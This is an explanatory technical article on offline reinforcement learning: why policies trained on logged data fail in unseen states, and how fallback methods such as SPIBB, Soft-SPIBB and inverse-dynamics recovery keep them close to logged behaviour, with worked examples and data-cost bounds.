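# Falling back to behaviour-consistent actions when an offline reinforcement learning policy leaves its data

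## What goes wrong when a policy trained on logged data leaves that data?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions using only a fixed record of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour after it acts and observes the result and the reward. The offline approach is useful when records exist but experiments by a half-trained program would be dangerous or expensive. A hospital may hold years of treatment histories, for example, and a robotics laboratory may hold a record of every grasp its arms have attempted. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would find it difficult to use even a fully trained policy to treat patients, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question, so learning from records may be the only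 option in medicine.

Once a trained agent acts in the world, it can reach situations that the logged data does not cover, where nobody has tested its choices. Researchers have built several safeguards that return the agent to logged behaviour or to familiar situations when this happens. The action or policy that a safeguard substitutes for the learned choice is called the fallback.

### The log and the value function

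At each step the environment is in a state $s$, such as a patient's measurements or the joint angles of a robot. The agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. One such record $(s,a,r,s')$ is a transition. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

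$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

The value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one decision to the value of the next:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

Q-learning, the best-known algorithm built on this recursion, is designed to find the best policy, so it replaces the average over next actions with a maximum. Its Bellman update takes a transition from the data, computes the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards it. Repeating the update over many transitions carries information about late rewards back to early decisions. The greedy policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. In all but tiny problems, the estimates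 are stored in a neural network, which outputs a value for any state-action pair, including pairs that never appear in the data.

In the offline setting, the learner receives only a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions. The behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ that produced them may be a physician, an older controller, or a mixture of several policies. The learner usually does not know $\pi_\beta$, but where states recur, it can estimate the policy by counting how often each action was taken in each state. Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of such data, is supervised imitation of the logged actions. The support of the data is the set of states or actions with non-zero probability under the data distribution.

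Imitation alone cannot do much better than the people or programs it imitates. An offline learner is supposed to do better, partly by stitching, which means combining good parts of different logged trajectories into one that was never logged. To do this, it must judge actions that differ from the usual ones. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions from data that record only what happened.

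### How an untried action gets the highest value

In a hypothetical example, a driverless cart reaches a bend, state B, where it can brake or swerve. The log contains many instances of braking in this state but none of swerving.

| Action in state B | In the log? | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Swerve | No | 2 | 14 |

The estimate for braking is right because the data constrain it. The estimate of 14 for swerving is extrapolated from other states and actions, and the log contains no transition that would correct it. Training then goes as follows, with $\gamma=0.9$.

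1. One step before the bend, in state A, the logged action earns a reward of 1 and leads to B. The update computes the target $1+0.9\times\max(10,14)=13.6$. The correct figure is $1+0.9\times10=10$.
2. One step earlier still, the logged action again earns 1 and leads to A. Its target becomes $1+0.9\times13.6=13.24$, where the correct figure is once more 10. The error has now spread to two actions that the log covers well.
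3. In use, the greedy policy reaches B and swerves, because 14 exceeds 10. The return from A is $1+0.9\times2=2.8$.

The drivers in the log earned 10 from the same spot.

This can happen even when the network's guesses are right on average. Suppose its guess for the swerve is 14 half the time and −10 the other half, which averages to the true value of 2. The maximum over the two actions is then 14 or 10, with a mean of 12, although the best action is worth 10. The mean is too high because the maximum keeps the guess of 14 but replaces the guess of −10 with the other action's value.

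In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning error in the estimated value of state-action pairs that are missing from the data. Missing data is the most obvious cause, but the paper lists others. A finite log gives a biased estimate of random dynamics because the update averages only over the next states in the log. Training also weights each pair by its frequency in the log, so the value estimates can be poor for pairs that the new policy visits often but the log rarely contains.

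Their experiments used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains one network to estimate $Q$ and another to choose actions, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, an agent learned only from a million transitions stored by a separate, deliberately noisy agent. In another, the data came from a trained expert, but the learner soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn. The strongest evidence came from training two agents on the same growing dataset while only one of them acted. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Because both agents learned from the same data, poor data cannot explain the difference.

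An agent that acts in its environment can correct its overestimates. In the cart example, it would swerve once, collect 2 instead of 14, and lower its estimate at the next update. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help such an agent, because they lead it to collect data where its estimates are uncertain. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset never gets this correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves for soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on a simulated running robot. The return first improves, then falls sharply as training continues. More data does not generally prevent the fall, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation.

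Researchers are still trying to stop policies from choosing unfamiliar actions when data are sparse. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a density model to keep the policy in well-covered regions, and test this method on benchmarks and a real medical dataset.

But an action outside the log may still be good. If the true value of the swerve had been 14, the estimate would have been right and the greedy policy would have beaten every driver in the log. There is no way to tell from the logged data whether such an estimate is correct or too high. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate the two cases by using the reconstruction error of a diffusion model (a type of generative model) to sort a policy's actions into familiar, beneficial and detrimental. Over 10,000 sampled states, the actions in the beneficial group had clearly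 higher Q-values. But those values come from the learned Q-function itself, so part of the benefit may be overestimation.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The swerve is an out-of-distribution (OOD) action: one that the behaviour policy would not take in a state that the dataset covers. An OOD state is one that the dataset does not cover. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, give the condition for trouble as a state with

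$$d^{\pi}(s)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\mathcal{D}}(s)=0,$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the density of states that the learned policy visits in the test environment and $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ the density of states in the data. Densities matter here because continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly; a state counts as covered if the data distribution has some mass around it.

Papers differ on whether an action taken in an OOD state counts as an OOD action. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an unseen state as having empty support, so every action there falls outside the support. Mao and colleagues use "OOD action" only for actions taken in states that are in the data. The narrower usage is more helpful because the problems of OOD states and OOD actions arise at different times.

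OOD actions cause problems during training. The Bellman target combines a next state $s'$ from the log with a next action $a'$ from the policy, so only $a'$ can be unfamiliar. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and Levine and colleagues both state that a shift in the states has no effect on training and appears only when the policy runs.

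Mao and colleagues trace OOD states to three causes. The first is the policy's own OOD actions, as when the cart swerves onto a verge where no logged driver has been. The second is chance, which affects even a policy that copies the log perfectly. The cart may brake as every driver did and still slide onto the verge on a patch of ice, or it may start the day on a street that isn't in the log. The third is outside disturbance, such as wind or a person pushing the cart. Suppressing OOD actions therefore addresses only the first cause.

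When the agent reaches a state outside the logged data, the policy network still outputs an action, extrapolated from other states. A bad action can carry the agent further from the data, where the network has no better basis for choosing the next one.

### How TD3+BC, CQL and IQL restrain a policy

Three widely used methods show how far the usual remedies reach.

TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3, a successor of DDPG. The policy maximises

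$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],$$

so it pays for each departure from the logged action. The weight $\lambda$ is a constant, 2.5 by default, divided by the average size of $Q$, which keeps the balance between value and imitation steady across tasks with different reward scales.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes the value estimates instead. To the usual Bellman error it adds the penalty

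$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ favours actions with high current estimates and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the log. Training thus pushes down the 14 for swerving and holds up the 10 for braking; with a large enough weight $w$, the policy's estimated value at logged states is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

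Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, learns without evaluating unlogged actions. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared loss, $|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$ for $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. It then clones the logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, $\tau=0.5$ makes $V$ the mean Q-value of the logged actions, and $\tau$ near 1 brings it close to the highest. For two equally frequent actions with Q-values of 4 and 10, $V$ is 7 at $\tau=0.5$, 8.2 at 0.7 and 9.4 at 0.9.

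All of these objectives average over states drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. On the verge, TD3+BC has no logged action to compare with the policy's, CQL has not lowered any value estimates, and IQL has no logged action to clone. The policy's behaviour there is therefore a by-product of training on other states.

Average scores can hide this. D4RL, the standard benchmark collection, scales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Across fifteen of its locomotion datasets, Fujimoto and Gu's totals average about 65 per dataset for TD3+BC and 40 for plain cloning. But when they ran each finished policy for ten episodes, the worst episode often fell far below the average for every offline method, while policies that TD3 had trained online showed little spread. TD3+BC is deterministic, so random action choices cannot be the reason. Fujimoto and Gu suspect poor generalisation to unseen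 states, but they did not isolate the cause.

Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from only one dataset and in a paper that proposes a competing method. They plotted the states that trained policies visited in a simulated runner task. Policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC both reached out-of-distribution states, and those states had extremely low optimal values. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) analysed how performance grows with more data and reached a compatible result. It found that performance is often limited by how the policy is extracted from the value function and how well it generalises at test time, and less by value learning than most researchers had assumed.

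Measuring behaviour in out-of-distribution states separately is harder. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) tests policies trained on mediocre data on states from an expert's dataset, and scores them by the squared distance between their actions and the expert's. The new method scored 0.458 against 0.462 for its predecessor on one dataset, and 0.560 against 0.582 on another. Differences this small are weak evidence of whether either policy would recover if it actually left its data.

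### Exploration by accident and on purpose

An agent trained offline can explore unintentionally when it meets unseen states after deployment. It can also explore deliberately in offline-to-online learning, where its operators let it collect new data after offline training and keep learning from that data.

Neither happens during offline training. Levine and colleagues place exploration outside the algorithm's scope and note that the learner may be unable to discover a rewarding region if the log contains no transitions from it. Deliberate exploration afterwards can help. Their tutorial cites QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that learned from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably with further online training.

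Online fine-tuning also brings extrapolation error back, because the agent enters unfamiliar state-action regions. According to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), Q-values there can be very inaccurate, and updates based on them can destroy the good policy learned offline. A narrow dataset from a single policy makes this more likely, and so does successful offline training. For example, CQL can train an agent to run using only transitions from random movement, but running takes the agent through states that random movement seldom reaches.

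A middle course is for the policy to adapt during use with only temporary parameter changes or none, as in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Under any of these arrangements, a fallback that cuts short accidental exploration will also cut short deliberate exploration while it is active.

### Where a fallback can sit

A designer can build the fallback into the rule that defines the policy, as in batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to remedy extrapolation error. A generative model trained on the log generates behaviour-consistent actions, which are actions the behaviour policy would plausibly have taken in the same state. A second network adjusts these actions within a small range, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value. The cart is then very unlikely to swerve, however high the estimated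 value of swerving, because the generative model has no examples of swerving to reproduce. In an OOD state, however, the generative model is itself extrapolating.

Recovery behaviour can also be trained into the policy through its loss. These methods add random noise to a logged state to imitate an excursion from the data, then penalise the policy unless its action from the noisy state leads to a next state like those in the log. Some judge the action by its predicted consequences, and others compare it with the output of an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one given state to another. The policy network learns the recovery behaviour, so nothing extra has to run after training. Whether that behaviour helps depends on how closely the noise resembled the disturbances that the agent later meets.

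A system can also fall back at run time, using a monitor that selects at each step between the learned policy's action and that of a cloned policy or an older controller. This requires no retraining, but the monitor needs a signal that the agent has left its data, and a Q-function that was never trained on out-of-distribution states is a poor source for that signal.

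## What is guaranteed if the policy copies past behaviour wherever data are thin?

In a problem with a limited number of separate states and actions, the simplest way to find where data are thin is to count how often the log contains each action in each state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that uses these counts. SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probability for every state-action pair with too few records and optimises only the rest. A theorem limits how far the learned policy's performance can fall below the behaviour policy's.

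The aim is safe policy improvement, meaning that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return should be no more than a stated margin below the old policy's. "Safe" refers only to expected return relative to the behaviour policy, so a poor behaviour policy sets a low standard. The method assumes that the learner has both the behaviour policy, such as the controller now in service, and a log of its decisions.

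### One state with four actions

SPIBB builds an estimated model $\hat M$ of the environment, with observed frequencies as transition probabilities and observed averages as rewards. It marks a state-action pair as rare if the pair appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the data. It then computes the Q-values of the current policy in $\hat M$, shifts probability in each state towards the well-covered action with the highest Q-value, and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

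Laroche and colleagues give an example of this shift in a single state. The table below uses their probabilities and Q-values. The counts are illustrative, with $N_\wedge=12$, so actions 1 and 4 are rare.

| Action | Count | Behaviour policy | Estimated Q | Greedy policy | SPIBB, copying | SPIBB, capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
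| 3 | 15 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary greedy policy puts all the probability on action 4, whose high estimate is based on ten records. The copying variant leaves actions 1 and 4 at 0.1 and 0.2. It gives the remaining 0.7, previously split between actions 2 and 3, to action 3, the better of the two.

The capping variant treats the behaviour policy's probability as an upper limit for rare actions. It assigns probability to actions in order of estimated value, starting with the highest. Action 4 receives its maximum of 0.2, and action 3, which has no cap, receives the remaining 0.8, leaving none for action 1. On the estimated Q-values, the behaviour policy is worth 2.6 in this state, copying 3.0 and capping 3.2, but only copying keeps the guarantee. The estimate for action 1 comes from five records, so the capping variant may have dropped a good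 action.

The same rule can be written into the Bellman target, which spares the learner from building a model. Suppose the drivers in the cart example did swerve at the bend, but only once in a hundred visits, too seldom to pass the threshold. The target for the step before the bend is then

$$1+0.9\,(0.01\times14+0.99\times10)\approx10.04,$$

compared with 13.6 under ordinary Q-learning. The false value of 14 still enters the target, but only in proportion to how often the drivers swerved. If they never swerved, it doesn't enter at all.

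SPIBB also specifies what the policy does in states outside the log. Every action there has a count of zero, so the policy copies the behaviour policy completely, whereas TD3+BC, CQL and IQL leave the policy's behaviour in those states to extrapolation. This requires the behaviour policy to be available as a program that can be run in any state.

### The theorem

Let $\rho(\pi,M)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state in environment $M$. Let $M^*$ be the true environment and $\pi$ the policy from the copying variant. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

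$$\rho(\pi,M^*)\ge\rho(\pi_\beta,M^*)-\zeta,$$

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_\beta,\hat M)\big].$$

Here $\zeta$ is the allowed loss and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The term in brackets is the new policy's improvement over the behaviour policy in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the search includes the behaviour policy itself.

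The proof compares each policy's return in the true environment with its return in the estimated model. For a pair with at least $N_\wedge$ records, a standard inequality bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities by $\epsilon$, the square root in the formula. These errors add up along a trajectory, and a policy's two returns can differ by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The new policy and the behaviour policy each contribute one such difference, which gives the factor of 4 in the formula.

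Rare pairs would normally invalidate this argument, because the model is unreliable there. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem by bundling each well-covered action with whatever rare actions the behaviour policy takes afterwards, and treating the bundle as one longer action. The log contains proper samples of these bundles because the behaviour policy produced it, and the new policy carries them out in exactly the same way. Capping changes what happens inside the bundles, so the proof no longer applies.

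The term $2^{|S|}$ counts all possible sets of next states. It allows for the worst case, in which any state can follow any other.

### What the guarantee costs in data

Dropping the bracket, which only makes the result more cautious, and solving for the threshold gives

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Consider a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, where a loss of 0.1 and a 5% chance of the guarantee failing are acceptable. The fraction is $32/(0.01\times0.01)=320{,}000$ and the logarithm is $\ln(1{,}638{,}400)\approx14.3$. Multiplying them gives about 4.6 million records for each state-action pair that the policy is to change.

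An older condition, which Laroche and colleagues derive from work by Petrik and co-authors, has a constant of 8 instead of 32 and would need only about 1.1 million samples per state-action pair, but every pair has to meet it. In every SPIBB experiment, at least one pair was too rare for the older bound to guarantee anything. SPIBB's threshold applies only where the policy departs from past behaviour, and a designer can choose it freely.

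In practice, designers set the threshold far below what the theorem requires. The SPIBB experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. With 20 records per pair in the 10-state problem, the main term of $\zeta$ is about 48. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy's return can be more than 2 below the baseline's, and the theorem's bound rules out no possible loss until there are about 11,400 records per pair. The theorem explains why copying is a sensible rule and whether each quantity tightens or loosens the bound, but the evidence that SPIBB is safe with realistic amounts of data comes from experiments.

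### How SPIBB performs with small thresholds

Laroche and colleagues used a 25-cell grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The behaviour policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times, then measured the mean result and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

Plain optimisation in the estimated model improved on the behaviour policy on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a large log, and one lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. The capping variant outperformed the behaviour policy even in its worst 1% of runs, and the copying variant did slightly worse than the capping variant. A method that guards against the worst plausible model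 failed because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of each rarely tried action, matched SPIBB on average but did extremely badly in its worst runs on small datasets. It also worked well only when its penalty weight was near 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like plain optimisation, and at 0.004 its policy too stopped heading for the goal.

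In further tests on randomly generated problems, whether copying helped depended on how good the behaviour policy was. With a nearly optimal behaviour policy, only the two SPIBB variants were safe in their worst 1% of runs. But when the behaviour policy was close to random, almost any change was an improvement, so plain optimisation and RaMDP were safer than SPIBB on small datasets and also did better on average.

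The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used a random policy instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. The copying variant now did slightly better than the capping variant. Capping had previously benefited because a decent behaviour policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, but it loses that advantage when the actions in the data are random.

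Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, add some evidence from outside the original team. They divide methods into those that lower the value of uncertain actions and those that restrict which policies the learner may choose. DUIPI, one of the value-lowering methods, sometimes chose actions that the log did not contain. Its performance improved strongly when they forbade such actions wherever possible, so penalising uncertain values evidently did not have the same effect as restricting the policy directly.

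### Replacing the threshold with a budget

A hard threshold treats 11 records and no records alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows some change to any action, as long as in every state

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the count, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Moving probability between well-covered actions is cheap, and moving it to or from rare ones is expensive.

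The four-action state shows the difference. For simplicity, let the error be one over the square root of the count and the budget be 0.2. The faster of the two Soft-SPIBB algorithms moves probability from the action with the lowest Q-value to the one with the largest gain per unit of error.

1. Action 1 has the lowest estimate, and action 4 offers the best gain even after allowing for its larger error. Moving all of action 1's probability, 0.1, costs $0.1\times(0.447+0.316)\approx0.076$.
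2. Action 2 is next. The remaining 0.124 pays for moving about 0.229 from action 2 to action 4, and the budget is then spent.

The resulting probabilities are 0, 0.171, 0.3 and 0.529. SPIBB would have kept action 4 at 0.2, but Soft-SPIBB raises it to more than half based on ten records. A smaller budget would have limited the increase.

On random problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal behaviour policy, this algorithm beat SPIBB on average and in its worst 1% of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also varied the quality of the behaviour policy while keeping the budget fixed. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, the algorithm did slightly worse than the behaviour policy only when that policy was nearly optimal and the log contained fewer than 20 trajectories.

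The guarantee for the full algorithm assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a trajectory, with the expected error at the next state-action pair staying below $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample in which a state has one action that leads to $n$ end states with equal probability. Almost any branching environment has this structure. If the log contains 1,000 visits to the first state, each end state has only about $1{,}000/n$, so its error is about $\sqrt n$ times larger. With $\gamma=0.9$, the assumption already fails for two end states, because $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ exceeds $1/0.9\approx1.11$.

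The counterexample invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB performs badly. Another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues doesn't need the assumption, and limits the loss to $\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It requires the new policy to be at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state, according to the behaviour policy's Q-values in the estimated model. Stopping after one round of improvement meets this condition, but in their tests it was no safer and gave worse results on large datasets. Scholl and colleagues built the condition into a modified algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, and proved it safe. However, another variant with no proof performed best in their benchmarks, and they report that the provable bounds are useful only with huge amounts of data.

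### Tighter bounds

In the original formula, $2^{|S|}$ makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by changing only the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged. The proof breaks every random transition into a chain of yes-or-no steps that check whether the agent landed in state 1, then, if not, state 2, and so on. Each step has two possible outcomes instead of up to $|S|$. The chains add intermediate states, bringing the total to at most $|S|^2|A|$, and the logarithm becomes $\ln(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$. The required count now grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

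When each step has only two possible outcomes, Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter limit from the beta distribution, which describes what we can infer from the records about each outcome's probability. The table gives the number of records needed per pair under each formula, with 4 actions, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$.

| Bound | 10 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ | 100 states, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ |
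|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 4.6 million | 100 million |
| Two outcomes per step | 4.0 million | 21 million |
| Two outcomes, beta distribution | 2.8 million | 16 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues say that the two-outcome bound reduces the number of records needed by a factor of 10 for about a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 for these values. They consider more than 10 million records per state-action pair infeasible.

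The experiments therefore start from a hand-picked threshold, compute the loss $\zeta$ that goes with it, and find which smaller thresholds the new bounds allow for the same $\zeta$. They use 1,000 repetitions on the 25-cell grid, a 25-state task called Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering task. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data as the original. The new bounds still hardly help a user who wants a small $\zeta$ with high confidence.

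Larger reductions in the data requirement are possible when the designer knows which state-action pairs share the same transition probabilities, even without knowing the probabilities themselves. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the records of such pairs. On an icy grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same for every move, so each move adds to the evidence about all the others. If all 40 pairs of the 10-state problem shared their probabilities, the 4.0 million records could be spread over them at 100,000 each. They also discard actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are, which requires no data. They report that their techniques together make safe policy improvement more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude.

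### When the behaviour policy is unknown

A hospital's log contains what the doctors did, but there is no program that reproduces their decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace the missing policy with an estimate, the share of visits to each state in which the log contains each action. They prove that the loss grows by at most

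$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of logged trajectories, and the chance of failure rises by $2\delta'$. In the 10-state problem, with $R_{\max}=0.1$ and $\delta'=0.025$, about 27,000 trajectories bring this extra loss down to 0.1. That is little beside millions of records per pair. But no choice of threshold can shrink the term, and a large number of records from a few long trajectories doesn't help either, because the records within a trajectory depend on one another.

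The estimated behaviour policy is weak in the states where a fallback matters most. A state outside the log has no action counts, so Simão and colleagues assign every action the same probability there. SPIBB then acts at random in that state, whereas with the true behaviour policy it would follow an experienced controller.

On random problems with 50 states, using the estimate barely hurt performance, and average results were slightly better than with the true policy. The harder test was a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity and nine possible thrusts. An episode ends with a reward between −1 and 10, depending on where the helicopter leaves the permitted area, or with −1 if it flies too fast. Exact states never recur, so the method uses pseudo-counts, in which each logged record of the same action adds at most 1 to the count, and adds more the closer its state is to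 the current one. Simão and colleagues cloned the behaviour policy in two ways, with a neural network trained to predict the logged actions and with the pseudo-counts themselves. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 datasets. "Share better" is the share of trained policies that scored above the true behaviour policy's average.

| Method | Policy it falls back on | Share better, 3,000 transitions | Mean return | Share better, 10,000 transitions | Mean return |
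|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy alone | – | 50% | 2.27 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Neural clone alone | – | 0.2% | 1.47 | 3.2% | 1.88 |
| Pseudo-count clone alone | – | 0% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.26 |
| SPIBB | True policy | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB | Neural clone | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-count clone | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | True policy | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
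| Soft-SPIBB | Neural clone | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-count clone | 78.5% | 2.66 | 98.0% | 3.45 |
| RaMDP | None | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double-DQN | None | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

Double-DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning with no safeguard, did worse than either clone. With 10,000 transitions, falling back to a clone instead of the true behaviour policy did fairly little harm. With 3,000, SPIBB with the neural clone improved on the behaviour policy in only 58% of runs, compared with 93% with the true policy. The clone is worst when the log is small, which is also when SPIBB relies on it most. Even so, both SPIBB methods turned clones that were clearly worse than the behaviour policy into policies that roughly matched or beat it on average.

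The thresholds were very small, with a pseudo-count of 1 for the smaller datasets and 3 for the larger ones. Simão and colleagues chose them using earlier results and a search on the same simulated task. A hospital with only its log could not run such a search.

### Large and continuous problems

Neither theorem covers the helicopter experiments, because both assume a finite set of states with exact counts, while the experiments use a neural network and a distance that happens to suit the task. Laroche and colleagues had already tested SPIBB on the helicopter task with the true behaviour policy, using 300 runs for each setting. Ordinary deep Q-learning made the policy worse on average. SPIBB improved average performance with thresholds of 1 or more, and performance in the worst tenth of runs with thresholds of 8 or more.

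Counting is a weak point when the method is extended to camera images or full patient records. Researchers have developed pseudo-counts for such inputs, mostly to encourage online agents to explore, but Simão and colleagues found them too unreliable for a safety rule. A safety rule has to catch every unfamiliar state, whereas an exploring agent loses little by missing one. An alternative, high-confidence policy improvement, estimates a new policy's performance by reweighting logged returns. It needs no counts and has guarantees for infinite state spaces, but Laroche and colleagues note that the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

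Wienhöft and colleagues mention a version of SPIBB that handles large state spaces with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans from the current state by sampling possible futures. They still regard high-dimensional problems as a challenge. Engelen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most methods with the guarantee rely on discrete environments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the amount of data needed for each state-action pair "substantial" and presents SPIBB, with a user-specified threshold, as the practical alternative.

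## How can an inverse dynamics model pick an action that leads back to the data?

SPIBB copies the behaviour policy in every state outside the log, but this may not bring the agent back to states in the log. For example, a cart that has slid onto the verge needs an action that returns it to the road. Choosing such actions is called state recovery. One way to do it is to train an inverse dynamics model on the log to predict which action takes the agent from one state to another. Given the current state and a desired next state, the model then predicts an action that connects them.

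An inverse dynamics model gives a probability to each action that could lead from one given state to another. A forward dynamics model instead predicts the next state from a state and an action.

### The inverse model and Bayes' rule

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse model by Bayes' rule, using the behaviour policy and the dynamics of the environment:

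$$I(a|s,s')=\frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)}{T_\beta(s'|s)},\qquad T_\beta(s'|s)=\sum_a \pi_\beta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

Here $T_\beta(s'|s)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy moves from $s$ to $s'$ by any action.

Suppose 80% of the drivers approaching a junction brake gently and 20% brake hard. Gentle braking stops the cart at the line 30% of the time, and hard braking 90% of the time. For a cart that stopped at the line, the inverse model weights each action by the product of these two rates, which is $0.8\times0.3=0.24$ for gentle braking and $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ for hard braking. The resulting probabilities are 57% and 43%. Gentle braking is more probable, even though hard braking is three times as reliable, because drivers use it four times as often.

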